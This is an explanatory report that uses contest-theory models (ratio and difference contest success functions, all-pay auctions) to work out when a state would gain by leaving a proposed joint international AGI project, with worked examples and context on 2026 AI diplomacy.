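# Contest models of when a state gains by leaving a joint AGI project

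## The choice between a fixed share and a solo race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, more cheaply than people can. Companies in the United States and China lead the work towards it. Some researchers have proposed a joint project, in which several states would build AGI together through a single program and each would hold an agreed share of the program's value.

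Any member of a joint project can leave, start its own program (a solo program) and try to finish first. The prize for finishing first may be much larger than any share a treaty would grant. But the state may lose, and it pays for the attempt either way. Contest theory, the branch of economics about rivals who spend resources to win a prize, lets an analyst put a value on that gamble and compare it with the share.

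### What a joint project might look like

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most concrete design, "Intelsat for AGI", along with a draft treaty in plain English. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", roughly those that do not train frontier models without the project's permission and do not attack its members. Further countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Profits would be shared according to investment.

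Votes would also be allocated by equity, except that companies would get none. The US could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every point of equity carried a vote, the US would be 14.7 points short of two-thirds of the votes, and the other founders' 15 points would be just enough to make up the difference.

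The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, but the proposal it accompanies includes physical safeguards against one form of departure, the US seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Half the computing capacity would sit outside the US, leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. A smaller member that left to train its own frontier model would lose its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade with the project's members. A state could also leave without racing and still collect something from the 10% pool, so an analyst should check that option too. All these figures are the plan's guesses, but they show the kind of terms a member would have to weigh.

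Intelsat is short for the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that under the interim agreements of 1964, members put in capital and received a return on it, along with satellite service and free access to the technical data. Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which gave the US 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the US needed a further 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% together, so it needed some European support.

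European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, concluded that their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best terms they could negotiate. Those terms did not last. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the US vote at 40% and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out. By the 1980s regional systems were competing with Intelsat.

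In another design, a single publicly traded company in the US would build AGI, with no treaty organisation. Private investors and sovereign wealth funds around the world would buy its shares, perhaps in several classes with different voting rights. A state that wanted to leave could presumably sell its shares first and keep part of their value. This would change the comparison below, which assumes that a state forfeits its whole share when it leaves.

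In all of these designs, a state's share of the total value can differ from its share of the equity. The eight smaller founders in the 2026 plan would average under 2% of the equity each. They would also get influence over how the project develops AI, the right to buy frontier chips, and some protection against another country controlling AGI alone. For a small state, these benefits could easily be worth more than the dividends.

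### Where things stand in December 2026

No joint project in this sense exists. The closest is a European laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026 to combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

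EFAI has no agreed division of the proceeds, which is the feature that matters most here. The laboratory is a non-profit, and according to Paperjam's *IA*, the seven states have not yet settled what each will contribute, let alone what each might receive. Its opening budget is also small, about a thousandth of the $1 trillion that the largest single training run will cost by the end of the decade if current trends hold, according to the 2026 Intelsat plan.

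A larger group of 29 states, including Russia and Brazil, agreed before the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had first proposed a year earlier. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organization as a step towards coordinated governance, which is a looser commitment than building AGI together.

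The US and China, whose participation would matter most, are talking about incidents and limits. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the Washington summit that followed, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. According to China's account, as summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), the dialogue can continue and the two countries can act jointly against misuse of AI.

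Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. According to the same article, the two presidents are expected to meet next in mid-December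 at the G20 summit in Miami. So the two governments are negotiating rules for a race that both intend to continue, and their published agenda does not include a joint project with shares.

Few other states would have much chance in a race alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, though such countries can keep some independence by acting together. For most potential members, a solo program is about as plausible as a rival satellite system was for Europeans in 1964. The choice between staying and leaving is closest for the US, for China if it joined, and perhaps for a bloc that left together.

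### Why leaving is a contest

Game theorists often model the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from such a game between the US and China. In that game, cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the equilibrium (the outcome where neither side gains by changing only its own choice) is mutual sabotage.

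A state that leaves a joint AGI project must decide how much to spend on its own program, knowing that others are making the same decision. Economists call this kind of situation a contest. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has only two options.

A state that builds power plants and data centres and then loses the race cannot get back the electricity and engineers' time that went into its training runs. It can still use the buildings for ordinary AI services, so an analyst should count only the spending that the state cannot recover.

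In a race, a state that doubles its budget may provoke its rival into doing the same, which leaves both with their original odds of winning and less money. The value of leaving therefore depends on how much each state spends once all of them have adjusted to the others' budgets, and the leaver's current lead can be a poor guide to that spending.

The reward also depends on where a state finishes relative to others. A program that would be very valuable without competitors may be worth little if another state builds AGI six months earlier. People disagree about how much value a state loses by coming second, and the answer matters because a state has little reason to race if second place is worth nearly as much as first.

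### The exit condition

Six quantities are enough to state the comparison.

- J, the joint value, is what the joint project is worth to all its members together, net of its costs.
- s, the fixed share, is the fraction of J promised to the member in question, whatever happens during development.
- W, the winner's payoff, is what the state gets if it leaves and wins the race, before subtracting what it spent.
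- L, the loser's payoff, is what it gets if it leaves and loses, again before subtracting what it spent.
- D, the prize spread, is W minus L.
- u, the net contest payoff, is the state's chance of winning minus its spending, with the spending expressed as a fraction of D. Both are equilibrium values: each rival is spending the amount that serves it best given what the others spend.

J, W and L must be measured in the same units and from the same zero. L can be negative, because losing could leave a state worse off than it is today if the winner ends up controlling the losers, as some advocates of a joint project fear.

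A state that stays gets s·J. Suppose one that leaves wins with probability p and spends x. Its expected payoff is

p·W + (1 − p)·L − x.

Since W is L + D, this equals L + p·D − x, and taking D out of the last two terms gives L + D·(p − x/D). The bracket is u. Leaving therefore pays when

**L + D·u > s·J.**

This is the exit condition. The left side is the expected payoff of a state that leaves. That state is guaranteed the loser's payoff, and it also expects to gain part of the prize spread, net of what it spends on the race.

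Suppose J = 100 and s = 0.4, so staying is worth 40. Suppose also that W = 90 and L = 10, so D = 80, and that u = 0.3. (Calculating u requires a model of the race, which comes later.) Leaving is then worth 10 + 80 × 0.3 = 34. The state should stay, even though winning the race would bring it more than twice its share.

The margin is fairly small. If nothing else changes, leaving becomes the better choice once u rises above 0.375 or the member's share falls below 0.34.

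A u of 0.3 could come from an even chance of winning combined with spending of 16, a fifth of the prize spread. An official who looked only at the odds would average 90 and 10, get 50, and recommend leaving. Subtracting the 16 leaves 34, which reverses the advice. The deduction should include only spending caused by leaving. If the state would have built the same data centres as a member, their cost does not count against leaving.

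### The bargaining principle behind it

The comparison is a version of one in the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which two states divide something worth 1. If one of them would win a war with probability p and fighting would cost it c, it expects p − c from war and will reject any settlement that gives it less. The exit condition reduces to the same test when J and W are both 1 and L is 0, and the state then leaves if u, its chance of winning minus its costs, is greater than s.

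Fearon's main point was that fighting destroys value, so some division should exist that both sides prefer to war. The same holds in the example above. If the state's only rival faces identical numbers, the race is worth 34 to each of them, or 68 in total, while the joint project is worth 100. Fearon gave most weight to two reasons why states still fail to agree. They have private information about their own strength and an incentive to exaggerate it, and they cannot commit to honouring a bargain after the balance of power has shifted.

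In Robert Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), a state is dissatisfied when it expects to gain more by force than it gets under the status quo. The risk of war comes from a mismatch between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. Equally powerful states can still be at risk of war if the benefits are unequal, and a very unequal balance of power can be peaceful if the stronger side already has most of the benefits.

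A fixed share has this problem because it stays the same while the members' strengths change. The project itself may change those strengths, since a member that learns how to build AGI inside the project is better placed to build it outside. Intelsat's founders dealt with shifting positions by agreeing in advance to renegotiate, which was workable for a satellite network that took years to build. Renegotiating would be harder if a member's prospects improved sharply within a few months.

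### What the analyst has to supply

The exit condition is simple, but most of its terms need work. The inputs come up in this order:

1. A contest success function, the formula that turns the rivals' efforts into each one's probability of winning. Its main parameter is decisiveness, r, which measures how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. Near 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high values the larger effort almost always wins.
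2. The strength ratio, a, which is the rival's cost of a unit of effort divided by the leaver's. Above 1, the leaver is the stronger side. American chip controls, for instance, raise China's costs and so raise a for the US. Together r and a determine u.
3. The payoffs W and L, and with them the prize spread.
4. The joint value, the member's share, and a judgement about whether the remaining members would carry on together or split up after a departure.
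5. The probability of a catastrophe that would hit every state, both with the joint project intact and with a race under way.
6. Evidence for the values of r and D, and an allowance for the ways in which real people depart from equilibrium play.

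## Choosing the formula that turns effort into a chance of winning

Economists mostly use one of three contest success functions, which can give very different odds for the same race and therefore different values of u in the exit condition.

Let x be the leaver's effort and y its rival's. Effort means useful research input, such as computing power used in experiments and training runs, not the money spent on it.

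### The ratio form

The most common formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking (spending to capture wealth that already exists, as when firms lobby for a monopoly). The leaver wins with probability

**p = x^r / (x^r + y^r),**

where r is decisiveness. The leaver's odds, p/(1 − p), are then (x/y)^r. If the two sides split their total effort 60:40, the larger side has 1.5 times its rival's effort. Its odds are 1.5 to 1 when r = 1, and 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, when r = 2.

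| Decisiveness (r) | Larger side's chance with a 60:40 split | Effort needed for a 90% chance, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 81 |
| 1 | 60% | 9 |
| 2 | 69% | 3 |
| 5 | 88% | 1.6 |

At r = 0.5, a state could not be confident of beating a serious rival on any plausible budget, but at r = 5 it could be if it outspent the rival by about 55%.

Decisiveness also affects how much a small program gains by growing. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out how a program's chance of winning changes with its effort when its rival's effort is fixed. When r is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. When r is above 1, each extra unit adds more than the last at first, then less. At r = 5, the gains keep rising until the smaller program reaches 92% of its rival's effort, where it has a 40% chance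 of winning. At half its rival's effort it has only a 3% chance, so a state that expects to stay well behind would get almost no chance of winning for its money.

The strength ratio, a, affects the chance of winning by changing how much effort each side gets for its spending. If chip controls make each unit of effort cost the rival 1.5 times as much as it costs the leaver, then a = 1.5, and equal spending splits effort 60:40 in the leaver's favor. The leaver's odds of winning are (a × its spending ÷ the rival's spending)^r. With equal spending, this cost advantage gives the leaver a 60% chance of winning at r = 1 and an 88% chance at r = 5.

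### The difference form

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the gap between the two efforts matters, and their ratio does not:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(x − y))).**

Here e is about 2.718, and m, like r in the ratio form, sets how strongly an advantage in effort affects the chance of winning. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest where the two efforts are equal. Each extra unit of lead multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. With efforts of 60 and 40, setting m to about 0.02 gives the side with more effort a 60% chance, the same as the ratio form with r = 1.

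Unlike r, m depends on the unit of measurement. An analyst who switches from billions of dollars to millions has to divide m by 1,000, or the formula will give a state with a modest lead a near-certain chance of winning.

A side that makes no effort can still win under the difference form. With m at 0.02, a state that does nothing against a rival effort of 60 wins 23% of the time. Under the ratio form, it always loses to a rival that makes any effort. Hirshleifer was thinking of war, where a country that surrenders may keep something because the victor would have to spend resources to find and extract all the spoils. He expected the ratio form to fit fighting under near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield and full information, and the difference form to fit wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

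A state with no program cannot build AGI, although it might steal a finished model. It could also benefit from AGI that someone else built, and Hirshleifer allowed p to stand for a share of the prize as well as a probability. But the exit condition already includes what a loser receives as L. An analyst who includes those benefits in L and also uses the difference form to represent them counts them twice.

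The two forms also differ in whether a race has to happen. Under the ratio form, both sides staying at zero effort is never an equilibrium, because the smallest effort by one of them would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. The difference form has no such jump, so if effort costs 1 per unit, both sides can stay at zero as long as the prize is worth no more than 4/m. In Hirshleifer's example, m is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100, so each side makes no effort and has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 50.

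One side may also make no effort while the other continues. Hirshleifer kept m at 0.04 and had one side value the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side then makes an effort of about 66, while the second makes none and still wins 6.7% of the time. An analyst who picks the difference form for an AGI race should be ready to defend results like these, since they can make it look as if a state gives up little by leaving.

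### The all-pay auction

As r or m increases, both curves steepen, and in the limit they become a step, where the larger effort wins for certain and equal efforts have even chances. Economists call this an all-pay auction because, as in an auction where every bidder pays, the losers don't get their bids back. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's survey *Contest functions* (2013) lists lobbying and patent races among the applications of the all-pay auction. Lanchester's equations of military combat are an older example. Hirshleifer points out that in these equations the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

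The all-pay auction is a useful approximation when luck plays a very small part, though nobody should expect an AGI race to be quite this exact. It also lets us calculate precisely what leaving is worth. Levine and Mattozzi (2022) give some support for this approximation in *Success in contests*. They study a difference form with normally distributed luck and show that, as luck shrinks to nothing, the rivals' equilibrium behaviour approaches that of the all-pay auction.

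They also analyse a version in which the larger effort wins with a fixed probability, say 90%, however small the lead. This might suit a race in which the bigger program always finishes first but has a one in ten chance of losing its model to thieves. If an adviser says that the leader will win nine times in ten, but would give a different number if the lead were half as large, the ratio or difference form is a better description.

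### The assumptions behind the formulas

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both the ratio form and the difference form from axioms. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the contest between any two rivals depends only on their own efforts. Together with some basic conditions, such as that more effort helps the side that makes it, this leads to a formula in which each rival's effort, x, earns it a score, f(x), and its chance of winning is its share of the total score.

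One more axiom determines f:

- If multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, then f(x) must be proportional to x^r, which gives the ratio form.
- If adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves the odds unchanged, then f(x) must be proportional to e^(mx), which gives the difference form.

In an AGI race, the multiplication axiom implies that a state spending $15 billion against $10 billion has the same chance of winning as one spending $1.5 trillion against $1 trillion. That seems roughly right, although it could fail if the smaller budgets weren't enough to build AGI. The addition axiom implies that a $5 billion lead gives the same chance of winning whether the rival spends $10 billion or $1 trillion, which is hard to believe.

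Independence from irrelevant alternatives is also questionable. Suppose a state leaves the joint project and races the remaining members, while a third country publishes the weights of its models. The rival that is behind probably learns more from those models, so the third country's effort changes the odds between the other two. The analyst can allow for this by adjusting the efforts before putting them into the formula.

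*New contest success functions* (2014) characterises a family of functions that satisfy a mixture of the two axioms and include both standard forms as special cases. Jia and colleagues mention a simpler variant that adds a constant to each side's score. With r = 1, efforts of 60 and 40 and a constant of 20, the side making the larger effort has an 80/140, or 57%, chance of winning, and a side that makes no effort against 60 wins 20% of the time. The constant could represent know-how that a state takes with it when it leaves the joint project, though it matters less as budgets grow.

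### Where decisiveness could come from

The axioms do not say how large r should be. For that, an analyst needs some account of how luck enters the race.

Suppose each side's performance depends on its effort and on luck, and the better performance wins. If luck adds to effort, the result is a difference form. Jia and colleagues report that luck drawn from the extreme value distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, gives exactly the logistic curve. If luck multiplies effort, the result can be the ratio form. Exponentially distributed luck gives r = 1, and a related family of distributions gives any other value, with a higher r meaning that luck matters less. *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2008) extends the idea to contests that rank everyone by noisy output and reward more than one place, which is relevant if coming second in the AGI race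 is worth something.

The ratio form is the logistic difference form applied to the logarithm of effort, because logarithms turn ratios into differences. Suppose that every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to a system's capability, and that the more capable system wins, subject to luck. A difference form in capability is then a ratio form in computing power, and r is the capability gained from a given percentage increase in computing power, divided by the typical size of the luck.

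Another derivation, which goes back to Fullerton and McAfee's *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), starts from the way researchers search for ideas. Kirkegaard's *Log-Supermodular Contests* (2024) gives a version of it. Suppose one program runs 60 experiments and another runs 40, each experiment produces an idea whose quality is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the best idea wins. Each of the 100 experiments has the same chance of producing the best idea, so the first program wins 60% of the time. This is the ratio form with r = 1. If a program must quadruple its budget to double its experiments, r is 0.5 when the analyst measures effort in money.

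In a patent race, speed decides the winner and the quality of the idea does not matter. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that some of these races are also Tullock contests. Suppose that at every moment each program has some chance of making the discovery, at a rate h(x) for one side and h(y) for the other, and that the first to make it takes a prize of value V. If ρ is the rate at which the rivals discount future rewards, the first side's expected payoff is

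V · h(x) / (h(x) + h(y) + ρ) − x.

With discovery rates of 0.3 and 0.2 a year and no discounting, the first program wins 60% of the time. With 5% discounting, its expected reward falls from 60% of the prize to about 55%, because a prize that arrives later is worth less. If h(x) = x^r, the payoff approaches that of the ratio form as the discount rate ρ approaches zero. This result holds only for r up to 1, where extra spending has constant or diminishing returns, and it also limits how large the prize can be.

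This is probably the best theoretical reason to start with r = 1 or a little less. But in this kind of race, the chance of a discovery today depends only on what a program spends today. Real programs build on earlier work, and that can change the result a great deal. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes a race in which a firm's chance of discovery grows with its accumulated experience. If both firms would lose money by staying in until one of them succeeds, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep the follower out. Although discovery is still a matter of chance, the follower gives up because it expects to stay behind for the whole race.

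For a state considering leaving, a late start could matter more than the exact value of r. If it starts its solo program a few months after the other members, it may find the race no longer worth entering.

### What would raise or lower r in an AGI race

The following points are arguments about mechanisms, not measurements. Estimates of r from other kinds of contest are a separate matter.

Predictable returns to computing power would raise r, because luck matters little if a larger training run reliably produces a more capable system. If AGI instead depends on a conceptual breakthrough that any good team might make by chance, r is lower.

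A race with many steps should be more decisive than a short one. Suppose AGI takes 100 steps of similar size, luck at each step is independent, and the side with the most total progress wins. The expected lead from greater effort grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the combined effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. So r would be about ten times as high as for a single step.

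Shared knowledge lowers r. With the 60:40 split and r = 1, the larger side has a 60% chance of winning. If each side gets half the benefit of the other's work through publications, staff who change jobs, or spying, the effective efforts become 80 and 70, and that chance falls to 53%. Without any sharing, r would have to be about a third to produce the same odds. After a state left the joint project, both it and the remaining members would presumably try to keep their results secret, so r might be higher than experience with open research suggests.

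Bottlenecks also lower r if the analyst measures effort in money. When a state has already hired most of the available experts and bought most of the chips, doubling its budget may add little to its research.

AI systems that speed up AI research are harder to assess. They would let a leader turn a small lead into a large one, but they would amplify a lead that came from luck just as much as one that came from spending. If this feedback starts early, the outcome could depend heavily on which side happened to get a good result first, and r for total effort might not be high. If it starts late, after years in which luck has mostly averaged out, the bigger spender is likely to be ahead when it begins. A claim that "the leader will pull away" therefore doesn't show that r is high, because it is about a lead in capability and r is about a lead in effort.

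Export controls on chips, which act on a, change r only if they also change how much luck or shared knowledge matters.

### Picking a form and checking it

A few changes to the 60:40 race show how the formulas differ. The table gives the larger side's chance of winning, with r = 1 for the ratio form and m of about 0.02 for the difference form.

| Efforts | Ratio form | Difference form | All-pay auction |
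|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Both doubled: 120 and 80 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 100 added to both: 160 and 140 | 53% | 60% | 100% |
| Smaller side stops: 60 and 0 | 100% | 77% | 100% |

For an AGI race in which effort means dollars or chips, the ratio form is the sensible default because its results don't depend on the unit and stay stable when every program is growing quickly. The difference form makes more sense for a measure with no natural zero, such as how many months ahead one program is, because a six-month gap is meaningful even though doubling both sides' months is not. Some models of AI races with a shared risk of catastrophe use the logistic form. An analyst who uses it must still work out what each extra month costs, because the exit condition subtracts spending. If each doubling of the budget buys the same number of months, the logistic form in months becomes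 the ratio form in money.

The all-pay auction suits a race that even a small lead in effort would almost always settle. It is too sensitive to small leads if well-informed forecasters would change their odds only gradually as the lead grew, because in this model one extra chip can turn certain defeat into certain victory.

A poor choice of formula usually shows up when the analyst changes the budgets. Suppose the difference form is fitted so that efforts of 60 and 40 give the larger side a 60% chance of winning. If both programs then grow tenfold, that chance rises to 98%, although the larger side's share of total effort has not changed. The formula is unsuitable unless there is a reason to think that scale alone makes the race so much more decisive. The ratio form has a different weakness, which is that it gives no chance to a program that stopped spending last month, even if that program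 had nearly finished. The analyst can fix this by counting accumulated effort or by adding a constant for what the program already has.

Two forms that give the same odds at today's budgets can still give different returns to extra effort. In the 60:40 race, one more unit of effort under the ratio form adds about 0.6 percentage points to the smaller side's chance and 0.4 to the larger side's. Under the difference form, it adds about 0.5 points for either side. The rivals would therefore choose different budgets under the two forms, and u would differ.

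Kirkegaard studies a broad family of noisy contests that includes the Tullock contest. He finds that many predictions about the direction of change hold throughout the family, provided that luck affects all the contestants in the same way. For example, if the weaker side becomes weaker still, both sides reduce their effort. The size of the change is less consistent across the family, which is a problem for the exit condition because whether a state should leave depends on the size of u. If the state's share is worth only slightly more or less than leaving, an analyst should do the calculation with more than one formula and see whether the advice changes.

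## What leaving is worth when the outcome is uncertain

With the ratio form, an analyst can calculate the net contest payoff u from decisiveness r and the strength ratio a by finding the budgets at which neither side would gain by spending more or less.

The simplified model has two sides, the state that leaves and the remaining members acting as one. They choose their budgets at the same time, and both know a and r. Each cares only about its average payoff, so an even chance of 100 or nothing is as good as a certain 50. To begin with, both sides have the same prize spread, D.

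### Solving the race

Let X be the leaver's spending and Y its rival's, both in money. A dollar buys the leaver a times as much effort as it buys the rival, so the leaver wins with probability

**p = (aX)^r / ((aX)^r + Y^r).**

The leaver chooses X to maximize L + p·D − X. Its rival chooses Y to maximize its own loser's payoff plus (1 − p)·D − Y. Each side gets its loser's payoff whatever it spends, so those payoffs don't affect the budgets.

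A side should keep spending until its last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected prize. The leaver's odds are (aX/Y)^r, so a 1% increase in X raises them by about r%. In terms of probability, each extra dollar adds r·p·(1 − p)/X to the leaver's chance of winning. The leaver therefore stops where

r·p·(1 − p)·D / X = 1, which means X = r·p·(1 − p)·D.

For the rival, whose chance of winning is 1 − p, the same steps give Y = r·p·(1 − p)·D. So both sides spend the same amount of money, even if one is much stronger. This is because a 1% budget increase shifts the odds by r% whichever side makes it, so it is worth the same to both. Each side raises its budget until a further 1% would cost as much as it is worth, so the two budgets end up equal.

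Since X and Y are equal, they cancel out of the formula for p:

**p = a^r / (1 + a^r)**

**u = p − r·p·(1 − p)**

Suppose a = 2 and r = 1, with the payoffs from the earlier example (L = 10, D = 80, and a share worth 40). The leaver has a two-thirds chance of winning, and each side spends 80 × 2/9, or 17.8. So u is 0.44, and leaving is worth 10 + 53.3 − 17.8 = 45.5. This is more than the share of 40, so the state should leave.

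Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, prove the general result and point out that each side's payoff, as a fraction of the prize, does not depend on its size. If D doubles, both sides double their spending and u stays the same. An analyst can therefore work out u before estimating what winning is worth, which is much harder.

*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) lists three ways economists have modelled a side's strength: as a multiplier on its effort, as a different exponent for each side, or as a difference in costs. Häfner and Nöldeke apply their multiplier after raising effort to the power r, so a side that is "twice as strong" has odds of 2 to 1 at every r. A side whose effort costs half as much has odds of 2^r to 1, which is the same only when r = 1.

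### Equal rivals

When a = 1, each side wins half the time and spends r/4 of the prize spread, so

**u = (2 − r)/4.**

The table applies this to the same example, in which staying is worth 40.

| Decisiveness (r) | Each side's spending, as a fraction of D | Net contest payoff (u) | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 20 |
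| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

Greater decisiveness (a higher r) makes leaving less attractive. When extra effort does more to improve the odds, both sides exert more of it, but they increase it equally, so the odds stay even. The u of 0.3 in the earlier example corresponds to r = 0.8. The state should leave only if r is below 0.5.

The two sides' spending uses up r/2 of the prize spread D, a loss economists call dissipation. Half of D is gone at r = 1 and all of it at r = 2. In the second case, a state wins half its races but on average ends up with L, the same as if it had lost without spending anything.

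Additional rivals make this worse. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the payoff to each of k equal contestants as 1/k − (k − 1)·r/k² of the prize, or zero once r reaches k/(k − 1). A state in a three-way race therefore nets 0.11 of the prize at r = 1, less than half of what it would net against one rival, and nothing once r reaches 1.5.

Economists have long doubted that real contests use up so much of the prize. Firms often spend very little on lobbying compared with what they could gain, which is known as the Tullock paradox. One possible explanation, from Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris's *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (2022), is that each extra dollar of a large prize is worth less to the contestants than the one before. In their example, the value of a prize rises with the square root of its size, so contestants spend half as large a fraction of a prize that is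 four times as large.

A government may not value $100 trillion ten times as much as $10 trillion, though it will notice the cost of a trillion-dollar program. This could matter a lot for AGI, because some estimates of the prize are many times a country's annual income. The analyst can account for this by measuring W and L by what they are worth to the government, on the same scale as the spending, and the formula for u still works. A government that also dislikes risk for its own sake would value leaving less than the formula implies.

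A race with several stages may also use up less than the whole prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves, for a broad class of such contests, that the rivals' total expected spending is always less than the prize is worth. The upper limit approaches the full value as the minimum number of stages needed to win grows, so this is little comfort if AGI requires a long series of steps. (In laboratory experiments, people tend to spend more than the formula predicts.)

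### Unequal rivals

The next table covers rivals of different strength. Spending is again shown as a fraction of D, and some rows look off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Strength ratio (a) | p at r = 0.5 | Spending | u | p at r = 1 | Spending | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.11 | **0.56** | 0.80 | 0.16 | **0.64** |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.12 | **0.46** | 0.67 | 0.22 | **0.44** |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | **0.375** | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
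| 1/2 | 0.41 | 0.12 | **0.29** | 0.33 | 0.22 | **0.11** |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.11 | **0.22** | 0.20 | 0.16 | **0.04** |

At r = 1, the formula for u simplifies to p², which makes the last column quick to check. For example, a state with a two-thirds chance of winning nets four-ninths of the prize spread.

Greater decisiveness hurts the weaker side by lowering its chance of winning and raising the spending. At a = 1/2, increasing r from 0.5 to 1 cuts u by more than half.

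For the stronger side, the two effects work against each other. At a = 2, the same change raises its chance of winning by 8 percentage points but raises its spending by 10% of the prize's value, so u falls slightly. At a = 4, its chance rises by 13 points and its spending by only 5% of the prize's value, so u rises. Spending rises less at a = 4 because the weaker side has so little chance of winning that neither side finds it worthwhile to spend much. Once a is above about 2.7 (the number e), greater decisiveness always helps the stronger side, within the range where this solution applies. At a = 2, u changes little, falling from 0.5 when r is near zero to a minimum of 0.443 when r is about 1.16, then rising to 0.446 where the solution stops applying.

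A state with an advantage of about 2 can therefore decide whether to leave without a good estimate of r, provided r isn't too high. The estimate matters far more when rivals are evenly matched. In the running example with r = 1, a state that is evenly matched with its rival would net only 30 by leaving, so it should stay. It would need a cost advantage of at least 58% for leaving to be the better choice.

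Cornes and Hartley (2001) show in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* that dissipation in contests of this kind is greatest when the rivals are equal. At r = 1, two equal rivals use up half the prize spread, while rivals with a = 4 use up only 32% of it. A close race between the US and China would therefore waste the most, and both would have the most to gain from avoiding it.

### When the solution applies

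The formula for u works only if the weaker side would rather take part than spend nothing. Its payoff, as a fraction of D, is (1 − p)·(1 − r·p), where p is the stronger side's chance of winning. This is negative if r is greater than 1/p. So, with a as the stronger side's ratio, the condition is

**r ≤ 1 + a^(−r).**

If the leaver is the weaker side, the analyst should use 1/a here in place of a.

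The condition always holds when r is 1 or less. When r is above 1, the condition holds only up to a limit that depends on how unequal the rivals are. The limit is 2 for equal rivals, about 1.54 at a = 1.5, 1.38 at a = 2 and 1.19 at a = 4.

At a = 2 and r = 1.5, for example, the formulas would have the weaker side spend 29% of the prize for a 26% chance of winning it, so it would do better to spend nothing. But then its rival could win with a token budget, and the weaker side would want to compete again, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable. Häfner and Nöldeke show that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. This needs proof because, when r is above 1, a budget that passes the last-dollar test might still be worse than dropping out. Higher values of r need a different solution, in which at least one side chooses its budget at random.

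### Checking a claim about the payoff

Häfner and Nöldeke also show that any pair of positive payoffs adding up to less than the whole prize arises from exactly one combination of strength and decisiveness in this contest. A state therefore can't work out from the theory alone what it would get by leaving. But an analyst can use the result to find the strength and decisiveness implied by someone else's estimate of the payoffs.

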